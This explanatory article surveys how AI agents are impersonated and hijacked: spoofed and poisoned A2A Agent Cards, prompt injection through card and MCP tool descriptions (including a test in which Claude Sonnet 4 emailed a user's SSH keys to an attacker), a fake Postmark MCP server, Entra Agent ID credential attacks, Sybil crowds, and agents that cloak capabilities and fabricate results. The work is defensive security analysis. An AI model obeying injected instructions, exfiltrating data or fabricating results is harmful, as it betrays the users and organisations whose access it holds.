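Both companies have money at stake. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon says it has to filter out AI-generated traffic before it charges advertisers, who don't want to pay for advertisements that only software has seen. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also argues,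 in a passage quoted by Staufer and colleagues, that AI assistants work "just like a human assistant". But a human assistant who phones a shop on someone's behalf would normally say so, so the comparison helps Perplexity's case less than it might seem to.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from its systems. The judge found that Amazon's refusal applied even if its customers had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. It held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog.

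The decision helps Perplexity but leaves the question of identification largely open, since a tool can lawfully enter a customer's account and still mislead the shop about who is clicking. The court was interpreting the word "access" in an anti-hacking law, at a preliminary stage and on the facts before it. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding.

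On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September, Amazon had taken Perplexity back to court and accused it of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store. Whatever the courts decide about hacking law, a shop can still try to block agents by technical means if it can recognise them.

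### Trusting names, blocking names

A website is easy to exploit if it gives known agents special treatment based only on their names. If a hotel exempts one popular agent from its limit on login attempts, any password thief can claim the exemption by using that agent's name. Checking only some of the names helps a little, but TechRadar notes that impostors will choose the agent with the weakest verification.

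Blocking every AI agent turns away customers. In Cequence's mid-October sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* similarly reports a study in which 77% of agents' interactions were on product and search pages. If the hotel blocks all agents, Anna's may book elsewhere. Cequence adds that a site that also blocks AI crawlers will drop out of the answers assistants give to potential customers. The point is sound, although Cequence profits when sites choose more selective tools over blocking.

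Blocking agents by name also gives developers a reason to stop identifying their agents, because it stops those that identify themselves and misses those that look like Chrome. On this view, Perplexity's refusal to adopt an identifying string makes commercial sense, since Amazon had already said it would not allow the assistant in.

Cequence advises sites to judge a session by what the visitor does. A visitor that goes only to the sign-in page and fails every time is abusing the site, whatever name it gives. Sites should apply extra checks and rate limits to payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account, where an impostor could do real damage. The hotel, for example, would let any agent look at rooms but ask Anna to confirm before charging her card.

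Cequence reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million requests to a consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. It is unclear how many requests came from AI agents. Cequence calls them "AI-agent requests" in its post, while Pogorelec describes them as unauthorised login attempts, which an ordinary script could also make.

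The advice is sensible, but the marketplace attack was an easy case for it. A more patient attacker could spread the attempts over thousands of addresses and mix them with normal browsing. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, reports that disguised agents already behave enough like people to get past tools that separate bots from humans. Radware suggests CAPTCHAs that AI cannot solve. These would stop many impostors, but they would also stop Anna's agent unless she solved the puzzle herself.

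A website can tell from a visitor's behaviour that a visit is harmless and still not know whose agent is making it. The telecom carrier had good reason to let the disguised traffic in, but it had to infer from the timing of a browser update that its visitors were software. Signed web requests would let an honest agent prove its identity, but they can't expose an agent that poses as a person's browser and signs nothing.

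## How can one agent pose as another to other agents?

One agent can pose as another by publishing a false description of itself, because agents that need help choose other agents largely by their descriptions. An agent that hands a job to an unfamiliar agent has to decide how far to trust it before seeing how it behaves, whereas the marketplace and the telecom carrier could watch a visitor's behavior first.

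### How agents find each other

Suppose Anna's agent needs a room in a town where it has never booked before. It could browse hotel websites, or it could look for the hotels' own agents and deal with them. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation, sets common rules for dealings between agents. An agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file in which it describes itself. A shortened card for a hotel might look like this:

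```
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotel Booking Agent",
  "description": "Books and changes rooms at the Harbour Hotel.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Harbour Hotel" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [ { "url": "https://agent.harbour.example" } ],
  "skills": [ { "id": "book-room", "description": "Books a room." } ],
  "securitySchemes": { ... },
  "signatures": [ ... ]
}
```

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how an orchestrating agent, one that passes tasks to other agents, uses these files:

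1. The user gives the orchestrating agent a task and the web addresses of one or more possible providers.
2. The agent requests the card at each address.
3. It places the free text from the cards in the context of its language model, alongside the task.
4. The model decides which provider to use, if any.
5. The chosen provider does the job and returns the result.

No person reviews the cards at any stage. The addresses can come from a setting that somebody typed in, a registry that lists agents, or a standard path on each provider's website. As Kong and colleagues point out, the standard path does not let an agent search by ability. Anna's agent can use that path to fetch the Harbour Hotel's card, but it needs a registry or similar directory to find agents that book rooms in that town.

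Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, eight of them mandatory. The language model reads the name, description, skills and provider details as ordinary prose. The "supportedInterfaces" field contains the address where the task will be sent, so whoever controls it decides who receives Anna's dates and card number.

Both fields that could support the card's claims are optional. The "securitySchemes" field specifies how a client must authenticate itself before the agent will work for it, but A2A does not require authentication. The "signatures" field holds digital signatures on the card. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, the specification recommends that clients verify a signature when a card has one.

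*Who's really calling?* (2026), a post from the software company Red Hat, compares an unsupported card to a business card. Anyone can print a business card that says "doctor", and any program that can publish a card can identify itself as the payment processor.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can cheaply register a new domain and publish a false agent card there, without breaking into any system. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described this threat in the month of the protocol's release. It warned that attackers could use a forged card to divert tasks and extract data, as well as to impersonate an agent.

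An attacker can instead break into a genuine provider's website and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more severe because the attacker benefits from checks the provider has already passed. A travel company that vetted the Harbour Hotel last year and put it on an approved list will keep sending guests to whatever address the hotel's card now contains.

An encrypted connection doesn't expose either attacker, because it confirms only that the client has reached the domain it requested, which is true in both cases. Even that confirmation depends on the companies that issue website certificates. Kong and colleagues cite a flaw in the email check at one of them, SSL.com, that could let someone get valid certificates for other people's domains.

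Agent registries could keep impostors out only if they check who is registering. Kong and colleagues found that two agent protocols, one from IBM and one from the AGNTCY project, do not specify who may register. An attacker could therefore list an agent that closely imitates the name and description of a legitimate one.

The hotel's agent has a similar problem with the agents that contact it. An A2A request carries the message and any credentials the hotel's card requires. If the card requires none, the hotel's agent cannot tell Anna's agent from anyone else who uses the name. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the request contains no verifiable reference to the legal terms under which the sender acts, so even a well-authenticated agent may be exceeding what Anna allowed.

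A protocol can require agents to identify themselves without enforcing it. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested the official server software for CORAL, a rival to A2A, and found two attacks that worked every time. An attacker who knew a session's ID could join its message stream with an arbitrary key, because the server never checked the key. An attacker could also connect under a made-up identifier, because the server logged the mismatch but left the connection open.

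### Telling a genuine card from a copy

If several cards appear to belong to the same agent, a client has to work out which one is real. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this by reading the cards. They used a model to generate a realistic card and near copies of it, each with one small change, such as a higher version number or a Cyrillic letter in the name that looks identical to the Latin one. The model under test received all the cards together and had to pick one for a task, and the attack succeeded if it picked a copy.

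The success rate was about 82% in each of three settings (travel, healthcare and finance), averaged across models that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 did best but still chose copies in some trials.

These rates look less dramatic beside the result of guessing. The paper describes ten copies for each genuine card, although its prompts imply nine. A random choice would land on a copy about 90% of the time, so the models did slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues also varied the number of copies and concluded that a few more fakes make the attack much stronger. Most of that increase is arithmetic:

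| Copies beside the genuine card | Copy chosen, as measured by Li and colleagues | Copy chosen by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

A further run with ten copies gave 99%, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than the main result.

The models had little information for telling the copies from the original. The card template had no signature field, and the basic instructions told the model to choose by ability, in which the copies nearly always matched the original. Many of the attacks counted as successful would also have done no harm. Of the nine kinds of change listed in the appendix, only an altered web address would have sent the task to a different domain. A model that preferred the card with the higher version number counted as fooled, even though the genuine agent would have received the task.

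The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often impostors would capture real tasks, but better evidence that a model cannot authenticate an agent by reading its card. Anna's agent would do better to compare the address on the card with one it already has good reason to trust.

### Text that steers the choice

An attacker may not need to use another agent's name if the wording of its own card can get it selected. In a small test by Kong and colleagues, a user asked the sample A2A client to book a flight with "the most feature-rich agent". When both available agents had plain descriptions, the client selected each of them some of the time over 20 queries. The researchers then rewrote one card so that it repeatedly claimed the richest features and included an instruction to select that agent first. After that, the client always selected that agent, which replied with an invented flight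 and a link to a fake payment page.

The new description echoed the user's words, which made the attack easier than it would be against an ordinary request. Kong and colleagues also combined the boast with the instruction, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

*Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, demonstrates that a model may treat part of a card's description as an instruction when software puts the card straight into the model's context without marking where the untrusted text begins and ends. This form of prompt injection can work even when the name on the card is accurate. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also cite an experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026), in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrating agents to addresses an attacker controlled.

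Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the possible manipulations into ten types with three aims:

| Aim | Types of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Influence which provider the agent chooses | Instructions to the orchestrating agent; inflated or unsupported claims; instructions to the software that checks cards |
| Misrepresent what the provider does | Misleading skills; skills that look harmless alone but are dangerous together; skills that don't fit the stated purpose |
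| Escape detection | Lookalike or disguised characters; padding with irrelevant text; misleading web addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

Misleading addresses and lookalike characters are the types closest to impersonation. The others mostly concern what an agent can do and why a client should pick it. A copy of the Harbour Hotel's card on a plausible new domain might contain no odd wording, so a tool that looks for manipulative text could easily miss it.

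### What the public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web archive to see how agents describe themselves in practice. They found 310 valid Agent Cards, fewer than one per 100,000 domains.

Two people read every card and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 and settled the rest by discussion. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

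The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its marketing copy included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for anyone recommending such tools. A human reader would take this as an ordinary boast, but a language model choosing between providers might act on it. This is much less serious than a stolen identity or a diverted payment.

The survey is some evidence that attackers had not yet filled the public web with hostile cards. But its labels rest only on the cards' text, so an impostor with a harmless-sounding description would have counted as benign. The survey also missed cards inside company networks and private registries, where much of the use of A2A may be. Li and colleagues list ten business products that supported A2A in November 2025, from companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP.

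Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of the 310 cards had signatures. That number would help readers judge whether it is practical for a client to reject unsigned cards. If only a few providers sign, a client that requires signatures will find almost no agents to work with.

### Screening cards before an agent reads them

The same team built a screening tool called SECCARD. It first rejects cards that lack the mandatory fields, then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as invisible characters, private network addresses and claims of unmatched accuracy. A separate language model, the "judge", also reads the text and rates the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, which limits the damage if text in a card manipulates it.

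The main test used 60 benign cards from the survey and ten altered versions of each, one for each type of manipulation. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals (its false-positive rate).

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of cards that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flagged cards that really are malicious is then:

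*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 cards, 10 of which are malicious. The judge catches 97% of the malicious cards, or about 10. It also flags 1.7% of the 990 innocent ones, or about 17, so only 37% of its warnings are correct.

The true balance of correct to false warnings could be worse, because the 1.7% false-positive rate comes from one card out of only 60 originals, a result that is also consistent with a rate of nearly 9%. GPT-5.5 also did worse on the 310 cards as the team found them. It caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. At those rates, the same 1,000 cards would produce about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones.

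| Source of the rates | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct warnings per 1,000 cards | False warnings per 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of real cards | 97.0% | 1.7% | 10 | 17 |
| Cards as found on the web | 89.3% | 5.0% | 9 | 50 |

A company that chooses a few suppliers a year could have someone read every flagged card. An agent that searches for providers on its own, thousands of times a day, would have to either reject flagged cards automatically and lose many honest providers, or admit them and accept the risk.

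The choice of judge matters even more. Nine judges with the same instructions assessed a third set of 260 cards, all malicious or suspicious and written by a language model. Their recall ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open-weight model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. High recall is not much use if the judge also flags many benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 of the untrustworthy cards from the web but also flagged 46% of the benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed five of the 28 but flagged under 1% of the benign cards.

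Inflated claims were among the hardest attacks for several models to detect, probably because honest companies make them too. The tests used fixed sets of cards, but a real attacker could run a draft through the same judge and rewrite it until it passed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to future work. They also didn't measure how many of the altered cards would have fooled an orchestrating agent in the first place, so the recall figures can't be read directly as the share of attacks prevented.

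### A valid signature on a false card

A signature addresses a different weakness than SECCARD does. If an attacker breaks into the hotel's website and changes the address on a signed card, verification will fail unless the attacker has also stolen the signing key.

But the attacker can delete the signature. A client that verifies signatures only "when present" will then treat the altered card as an unsigned one. To catch the change, the client must either require every card to be signed or remember that this hotel has signed its cards before.

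An attacker with a new domain can also sign a fake Harbour Hotel card. The signature will be valid for the attacker's own key, so the client still needs a certificate or a decentralised identifier (an identifier tied to a key without a central registry) to determine which key is the hotel's.

A card signed with the right key can still contain false statements. The Harbour Hotel could sign a card stating that its agent only books rooms, while the agent also passes each guest's travel dates to an advertiser. The client would know it was dealing with the hotel's agent but would be mistaken about what that agent would do.

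Li and colleagues use the term "capability cloaking" for an agent that declares one set of capabilities but has others that it leaves off its agent card. In their test, a single cloaked agent joined an otherwise honest team built from the official A2A samples. The system did not detect it in any trial. The team's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

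The cloaked agent had instructions to invent everything, inflate its numbers at least a hundredfold and attach a banner stating that the data was fabricated. The sample software evidently had little defence against even such obvious fabrication from an agent it had already admitted. A production system with basic checks on results might have caught it, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how the attack would fare against better-defended systems.

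Kong and colleagues suggest that agents should pass benchmark tests before others rely on their claimed abilities, and that a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) should tie each agent's description to its identifier. The tests would expose agents that can't do what they advertise, and the fingerprint would expose later changes to the description. Neither would expose an agent that behaves well during the tests and differently afterwards, because the fingerprint covers only the description, not the software behind it.

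### Impostor tool servers

Attackers can impersonate the tools that agents use, as well as other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to programs called servers that offer tools for jobs such as reading files or sending email. Each server describes its tools in free text, and the agent's model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues find that eight of their ten types of manipulation apply directly to MCP.

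The consequences can be more serious with MCP servers than with Agent Cards. People often install these servers as software packages on their own computers, where the tools may have access to private files. A server can also change its list of tools during a session. Kong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the description of a file-reading tool. When the user called the tool, Claude Sonnet 4 also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and emailed them to the attacker.

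In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a real case of impersonation. Somebody had published an MCP server called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of software packages. It appeared to come from the email service Postmark, which had nothing to do with it. Earlier versions sent email normally, but then an update began secretly copying every message to an outside address. Users who tested the server when they installed it would have found a working tool. They could have discovered the false name by asking Postmark, but they would have had to inspect the update to find the copying.

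## What can an attacker do with an agent's real credentials?

An attacker with an agent's real credentials can do whatever the agent is permitted to do, and the logs will show the actions as the agent's own. Unlike the fake Postmark server, the attacker uses no false name that someone could discover. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a useful example because four companies published their own tests of it in 2026.

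### Credentials in one place, permissions in another

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts and controlling what each account can access. Each organisation has a separate directory within Entra, called a tenant. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part series by Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, explains how Microsoft extended Entra to AI agents.

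An agent blueprint is a template that sets the name and basic configuration of an agent service. When an organisation adds a blueprint to its tenant, Entra creates a local representation of it, called a blueprint principal, which can create agent identities. An agent identity is the account under which one agent works. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant.

Suppose a travel company publishes a blueprint, and Anna's employer uses it to create one agent that books hotels and another that files expenses. Each agent identity has its own permissions, so the first can read staff calendars and the second can read receipts. But the blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents, and neither agent has a password or key of its own. When Compass Security, a security-testing company, tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity in 2026, Entra blocked the attempt.

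To act as the hotel agent, the software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names that agent. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for one with the hotel agent's permissions. Anyone who has the blueprint's credential can act as the expenses agent in the same way.

In Entra's older system for ordinary applications, an attacker could sometimes take over an application by adding a credential to its local account. Microsoft closed that route for agents by allowing credentials only on the blueprint. But a stolen application credential exposes one identity per tenant, while a stolen blueprint credential can expose hundreds, each with different access.

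Microsoft limits the damage by barring agents from some powerful permissions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents, and Entra blocked 97. Many of the rest may be harmless, but Compass Security classed six of them as dangerous enough to threaten a whole tenant. Entra blocked a permission that gives full control over applications but allowed a similar one that lets an agent add credentials to them. The tests took about two weeks, and Microsoft may have changed some of these rules since.

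### From one company's tenant into another's

In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated what a blueprint's credential can do outside the tenant where it was created. In the scenario, a parent company publishes a blueprint for personnel agents. A subsidiary with its own tenant uses it to create an agent that helps employees who are locked out of their accounts.

The attacker starts with a stolen account in the parent company's tenant. The account has the Agent ID Administrator role, which lets it add credentials to blueprints. The attacker adds one to the personnel blueprint. The blueprint has no agents in the parent's tenant, so the credential is useless there, but it also works in the subsidiary's tenant, where it lets the attacker act as the help agent. That agent can issue temporary passes that replace both the password and the second login step. The attacker issues one for the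 subsidiary's most powerful administrator and signs in as that person.

Every check in this attack returned the correct result. Entra had a record of the credential, and the agent had permission to issue passes. The subsidiary was vulnerable because its security depended on who could edit a blueprint in another company's tenant. An administrator at the subsidiary had consented to the blueprint once, and the two tenants needed no other connection.

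Datadog made the outcome as bad as possible by giving the agent a dangerous permission. An agent that could only read harmless data would have been of little use to the attacker. The scenario also assumes that the attacker has already taken over an administrator's account. Neither assumption affects the central finding that a credential added to a blueprint works for every agent made from it, in every tenant. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers compromised an ordinary application in one tenant and gained greater powers in another.

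Datadog Security Labs proposed defences in July. Most of them are available only to the organisation that published the blueprint:

| Defence | Publisher of the blueprint | Organisation that uses someone else's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can add credentials to the blueprint | Yes | No |
| Replace secrets, which are random strings like passwords, with certificates or federated credentials | Yes | Can only ask the publisher to do it |
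| Watch for new credentials on the blueprint | Yes | No |
| Remove dangerous permissions from agents | In its own tenant | In its own tenant |
| Build a local version of the blueprint | Not needed | Yes, where practical |

Certificates are harder to leak than secrets, but they would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker added a new credential instead of stealing an existing one. The subsidiary also could not have seen the new credential before the attack began, because its sign-in logs don't show that an outside blueprint uses a secret until someone has signed in with that secret.

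A local version of the blueprint is the most complete remedy because the organisation whose data is at risk controls the credentials, but it removes much of the convenience of using somebody else's agent. An organisation that can't build one and uses the publisher's agent is in effect granting the publisher that agent's permissions, and Datadog advises organisations to consider this when deciding whether to use it.

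### The administrator role that reached too far

The Agent ID Administrator role had been even more powerful a few months earlier. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, published in April 2026 by the identity-security company Silverfort, describes how someone with the role could take over accounts unrelated to agents, although Microsoft documented the role as covering only agents and related objects.

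Microsoft built agent identities as a special kind of service principal, the account an application uses to work in a tenant. The Agent ID Administrator role was meant to let its holder change the owners of agent identities, but Silverfort found that the holder could change the owner of any service principal. They could become the owner of a backup program's account, for example, give it a new credential and sign in as the program. In a recorded demonstration, a test user did this to an account with Global Administrator rights, the highest level in a tenant.

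Silverfort suspects that Entra checked for permission to manage service principals in general but did not check whether the particular one belonged to an agent. The documentation marked the role as privileged but the interface did not, which made the role look safer than it was.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, finished distributing a fix on 9 April and paid Silverfort a bounty. Entra now rejects such attempts with a "Forbidden" error, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft patches Entra ID role flaw* (2026) also reports.

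Few organisations had assigned the role by then, which limited the danger, but the accounts worth stealing were common. About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. Silverfort sells identity security, so its customers may not be typical, but agent accounts appear to have been widespread already while Microsoft still classed the platform as a preview.

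The fix restored the boundary Microsoft had intended but left the role's power over agents intact, so Datadog could build its demonstration on the same role two months later. Compass Security also found that Agent ID Administrators, AI Administrators and a blueprint's owners could all add credentials to the blueprint. A similar patch is unlikely because Datadog was describing the system working as designed, whereas Silverfort had found a bug.

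### Consent to a stranger's blueprint

In Datadog's scenario, the attacker has to break into the organisation that published a blueprint. It may be easier to publish a malicious blueprint and persuade the victim to accept it. The security company Proofpoint described this technique in November 2026 and named it BluePhishing. *BluePhishing* (2026) attributes the problem to how closely Entra's agent system resembles its older application system, which attackers already know how to abuse.

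The victim receives a link to a genuine Microsoft consent page that asks them to approve an agent service, so checking the web address does not protect them. After the victim agrees, Entra adds the attacker's blueprint to the tenant, and the attacker can use the blueprint's credential to create agents there without needing the victim's password. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian-language account of the research, puts the maximum at 250 agents per approval.

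What the agents can do depends on who clicked to approve their access. An administrator can approve access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own access. In Proofpoint's experiment, the new agents could read information about users and groups.

Consent did not protect the victim here because it granted more than the victim could see. Every blueprint principal automatically has permission to create agents. Compass Security found this permission in the tokens even when Entra's portal showed no consent to it, and Antipov reports that the victim's organisation cannot revoke it separately. The agents can also inherit permissions through the blueprint. These inherited permissions take effect when Entra issues a token and do not appear on the agent's own record, so an administrator who inspects a suspicious agent may see an account that appears to have no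 access.

Antipov writes that Proofpoint's researchers had tested BluePhishing only in an experiment, had warned Microsoft before publication and had no evidence of real attacks. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes a demonstration. Fadilpašić's headline, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), implies that criminals already use it, which goes beyond the evidence. "Spoof" is also misleading, since the attacker's agents are properly registered and do not need to borrow another agent's name.

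Compass Security had carried out essentially the same attack in its own tests months before the attack got its name, using a blueprint called "SuperFreeAI". In that version, the agent inherited a permission that let it add credentials to the victim's existing applications, so one careless approval could have let an attacker take over software the organisation had trusted for years.

Attackers already steal ordinary application credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a hacking framework built on AI agents, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets. Their agents then signed in as the compromised applications and took further actions inside the victims' organisations. The report doesn't cover blueprints, but a developer can leave a blueprint's secret in public code just as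 easily.

Proofpoint recommends restricting consent to outside blueprints, reviewing the permissions they request and watching the logs for newly created agents. Antipov reports that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, and thinks this gives attackers more opportunities. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) presents Microsoft's November changes to registration as protective. The November changes should make little difference to BluePhishing itself, because the attacker creates the blueprint in their own tenant. They could still lead more employees to own blueprints, and anyone who steals an owner's account can take over every agent made from that owner's blueprint.

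### One credential, many copies

The same weaknesses exist outside Microsoft's system. If the key for Anna's booking agent is stored in a file, anyone who copies the file can run a second agent with the same key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once and present the same credential.

Copying is often innocent, since a provider may run many copies of an agent to serve customers faster. But if a thief's copy of Anna's agent misbehaves, the hotel's logs show both agents' requests under one identity, and revoking the key stops both agents.

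A Sybil attack works the other way round. One operator runs many agents with separate identities and passes them off as independent. Suppose the Harbour Hotel lets each registered agent hold one room for a day without paying. Someone who registers 200 agents can hold 200 rooms and leave none for Anna. Every agent exists and every credential is valid, but the hotel wrongly assumes that 200 agents represent 200 customers.

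Otsuka and colleagues also use the term "Sybil attack" for copies of an agent that share a credential, for example to inflate the vote in a reputation system. Copies sharing one credential and an operator holding many credentials need different defences. A hotel that allows one room per credential will notice when 200 copies present the same one, but the rule won't stop an operator with 200 credentials. In Compass Security's tests, Entra tokens included the identifier of the agent's blueprint. A service could use it to count all the agents from one blueprint together, though the operator could respond by publishing more blueprints.

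An operator of agents needs only computing power to create a fake crowd, whereas someone organising a crowd of people has to recruit or pay them. Limits on how fast agents can register or act make the attack more expensive, but they also hinder companies with good reasons to run many agents, and a patient attacker can work slowly enough to stay within them.

### A valid credential in the wrong hands

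An attacker may not need to copy a credential, because an agent hijacked by prompt injection keeps its key and permissions, just as Ash kept its genuine account after the display-name takeover.

Sometimes an attacker can use an agent's access just by giving the agent a task. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), a product announcement, points out that an agent may act under a different identity from the person who gives it a task. An employee with little access of their own might ask an agent for a file, and the agent might fetch it with the access of the colleague who built it. If the agent is public, anonymous strangers can get files the same way. The file server receives the request from an authorised account and can't identify the person behind it, so the agent has to decide whether that person is entitled to the file. In tests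 by Siu and colleagues, models were unreliable at this sort of decision.

Otsuka and colleagues call these problems the "agent identity integrity gap". They mean that a credential can show that a trusted operator issued it, but not that the agent is carrying out its principal's wishes or that only one agent is using the identity. They describe three ways an attacker can exploit the gap: hijacking an agent through injected instructions, running many copies under one credential, and presenting a copied credential partway along a chain of agents that delegate work to one another. In the last case, the hotel's agent might receive a request from a specialist booking agent that appears to act for Anna's agent, and be unable to tell whether the specialist is genuine or a copy.

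In Entra, software can use a blueprint's credential to obtain an agent's token whether a language model, a short script or a person at a keyboard is in control. Otsuka and colleagues therefore overstate what a credential does when they write in their definition that it proves which model is running. Another statement in their report fits Entra better: current methods authenticate only the "container", such as a token or certificate, and not the model or its instructions.

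They also call the gap structural and argue that more engineering alone will not close it. That is convincing for hijacking, because checking an agent's keys does not reveal why it is making a request. It is less convincing for the other cases. Microsoft fixed the flaw Silverfort reported in under six weeks, and it could reduce the risk in Datadog's scenario by asking the subsidiary to approve each new credential before it works there. Hardware that ties a credential to one running instance makes copying harder, although Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can replicate the protected environment on other machines.

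One proposal for hijacked agents is to link credential checks to behaviour, so that an agent that starts acting strangely automatically loses its access. This could catch a booking agent that suddenly asks for payroll records, but it would probably miss one that books the wrong guest into the most expensive suite, since booking rooms is its job. Someone also has to monitor the agents, and a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that organisations monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of theirs, despite reporting 82% confidence in their ability to govern them. Microsoft has announced a feature that flags suspicious agents in Entra, but when Datadog checked in July 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed all of the feature's detections as offline.

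## Can anyone tell which model answers under an agent's name?

An auditor who sends a service hundreds of test questions can often detect that the wrong model is answering, but a person who receives one message from an agent cannot.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the user, while the agent's name and account remain genuine. If Anna's booking agent runs on Model X, its provider may well rent the model from another company and pay for each request. The agent's software sends text to that company's API (the interface through which programs use a service) and gets text back. Anyone who handles the requests along the way can save money by passing some or all of them to a cheaper model, so the agent's provider may know no more than Anna about which model is answering.

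The substitute can be a smaller model from the same family, an older version, another developer's model, or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.

### Unofficial resale services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Customers use them because the official services are expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable in their country. The researchers started with the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences and followed the web addresses in it to other projects. They found 17 shadow APIs, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 services have since closed.

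Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight advertised models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three of the services, which gave 24 endpoints, one for each model on each service. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, and another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

### How a fingerprint works

Language models have habits that show even in trivial choices. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, gave four models the same list of six animals and the instruction "Choose one African animal", 20 times each:

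| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose an unknown model answers "lion". Kimi gave that answer every time and Gemini 15% of the time, so the answer favours Kimi over Gemini by almost seven to one. Further questions add evidence. For each known model, the test essentially multiplies together how often that model gave each of the unknown model's answers, then selects the model with the highest product.

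With 10 questions, this method identified 25 known models 99% of the time. Yan and colleagues also hid the questions in what looked like a CAPTCHA and gave them to four real agent programs, including OpenClaw. They identified the model correctly 94.1% of the time from 10 answers and 99.7% from 30. They did this to warn that the operator of a hostile website could identify an agent's model and pick an attack that works on it, so making models easier to identify could also help attackers.

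Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, an older tool that sends a model a prepared set of questions, measures how far its replies are from those of known models, and reports the closest model.

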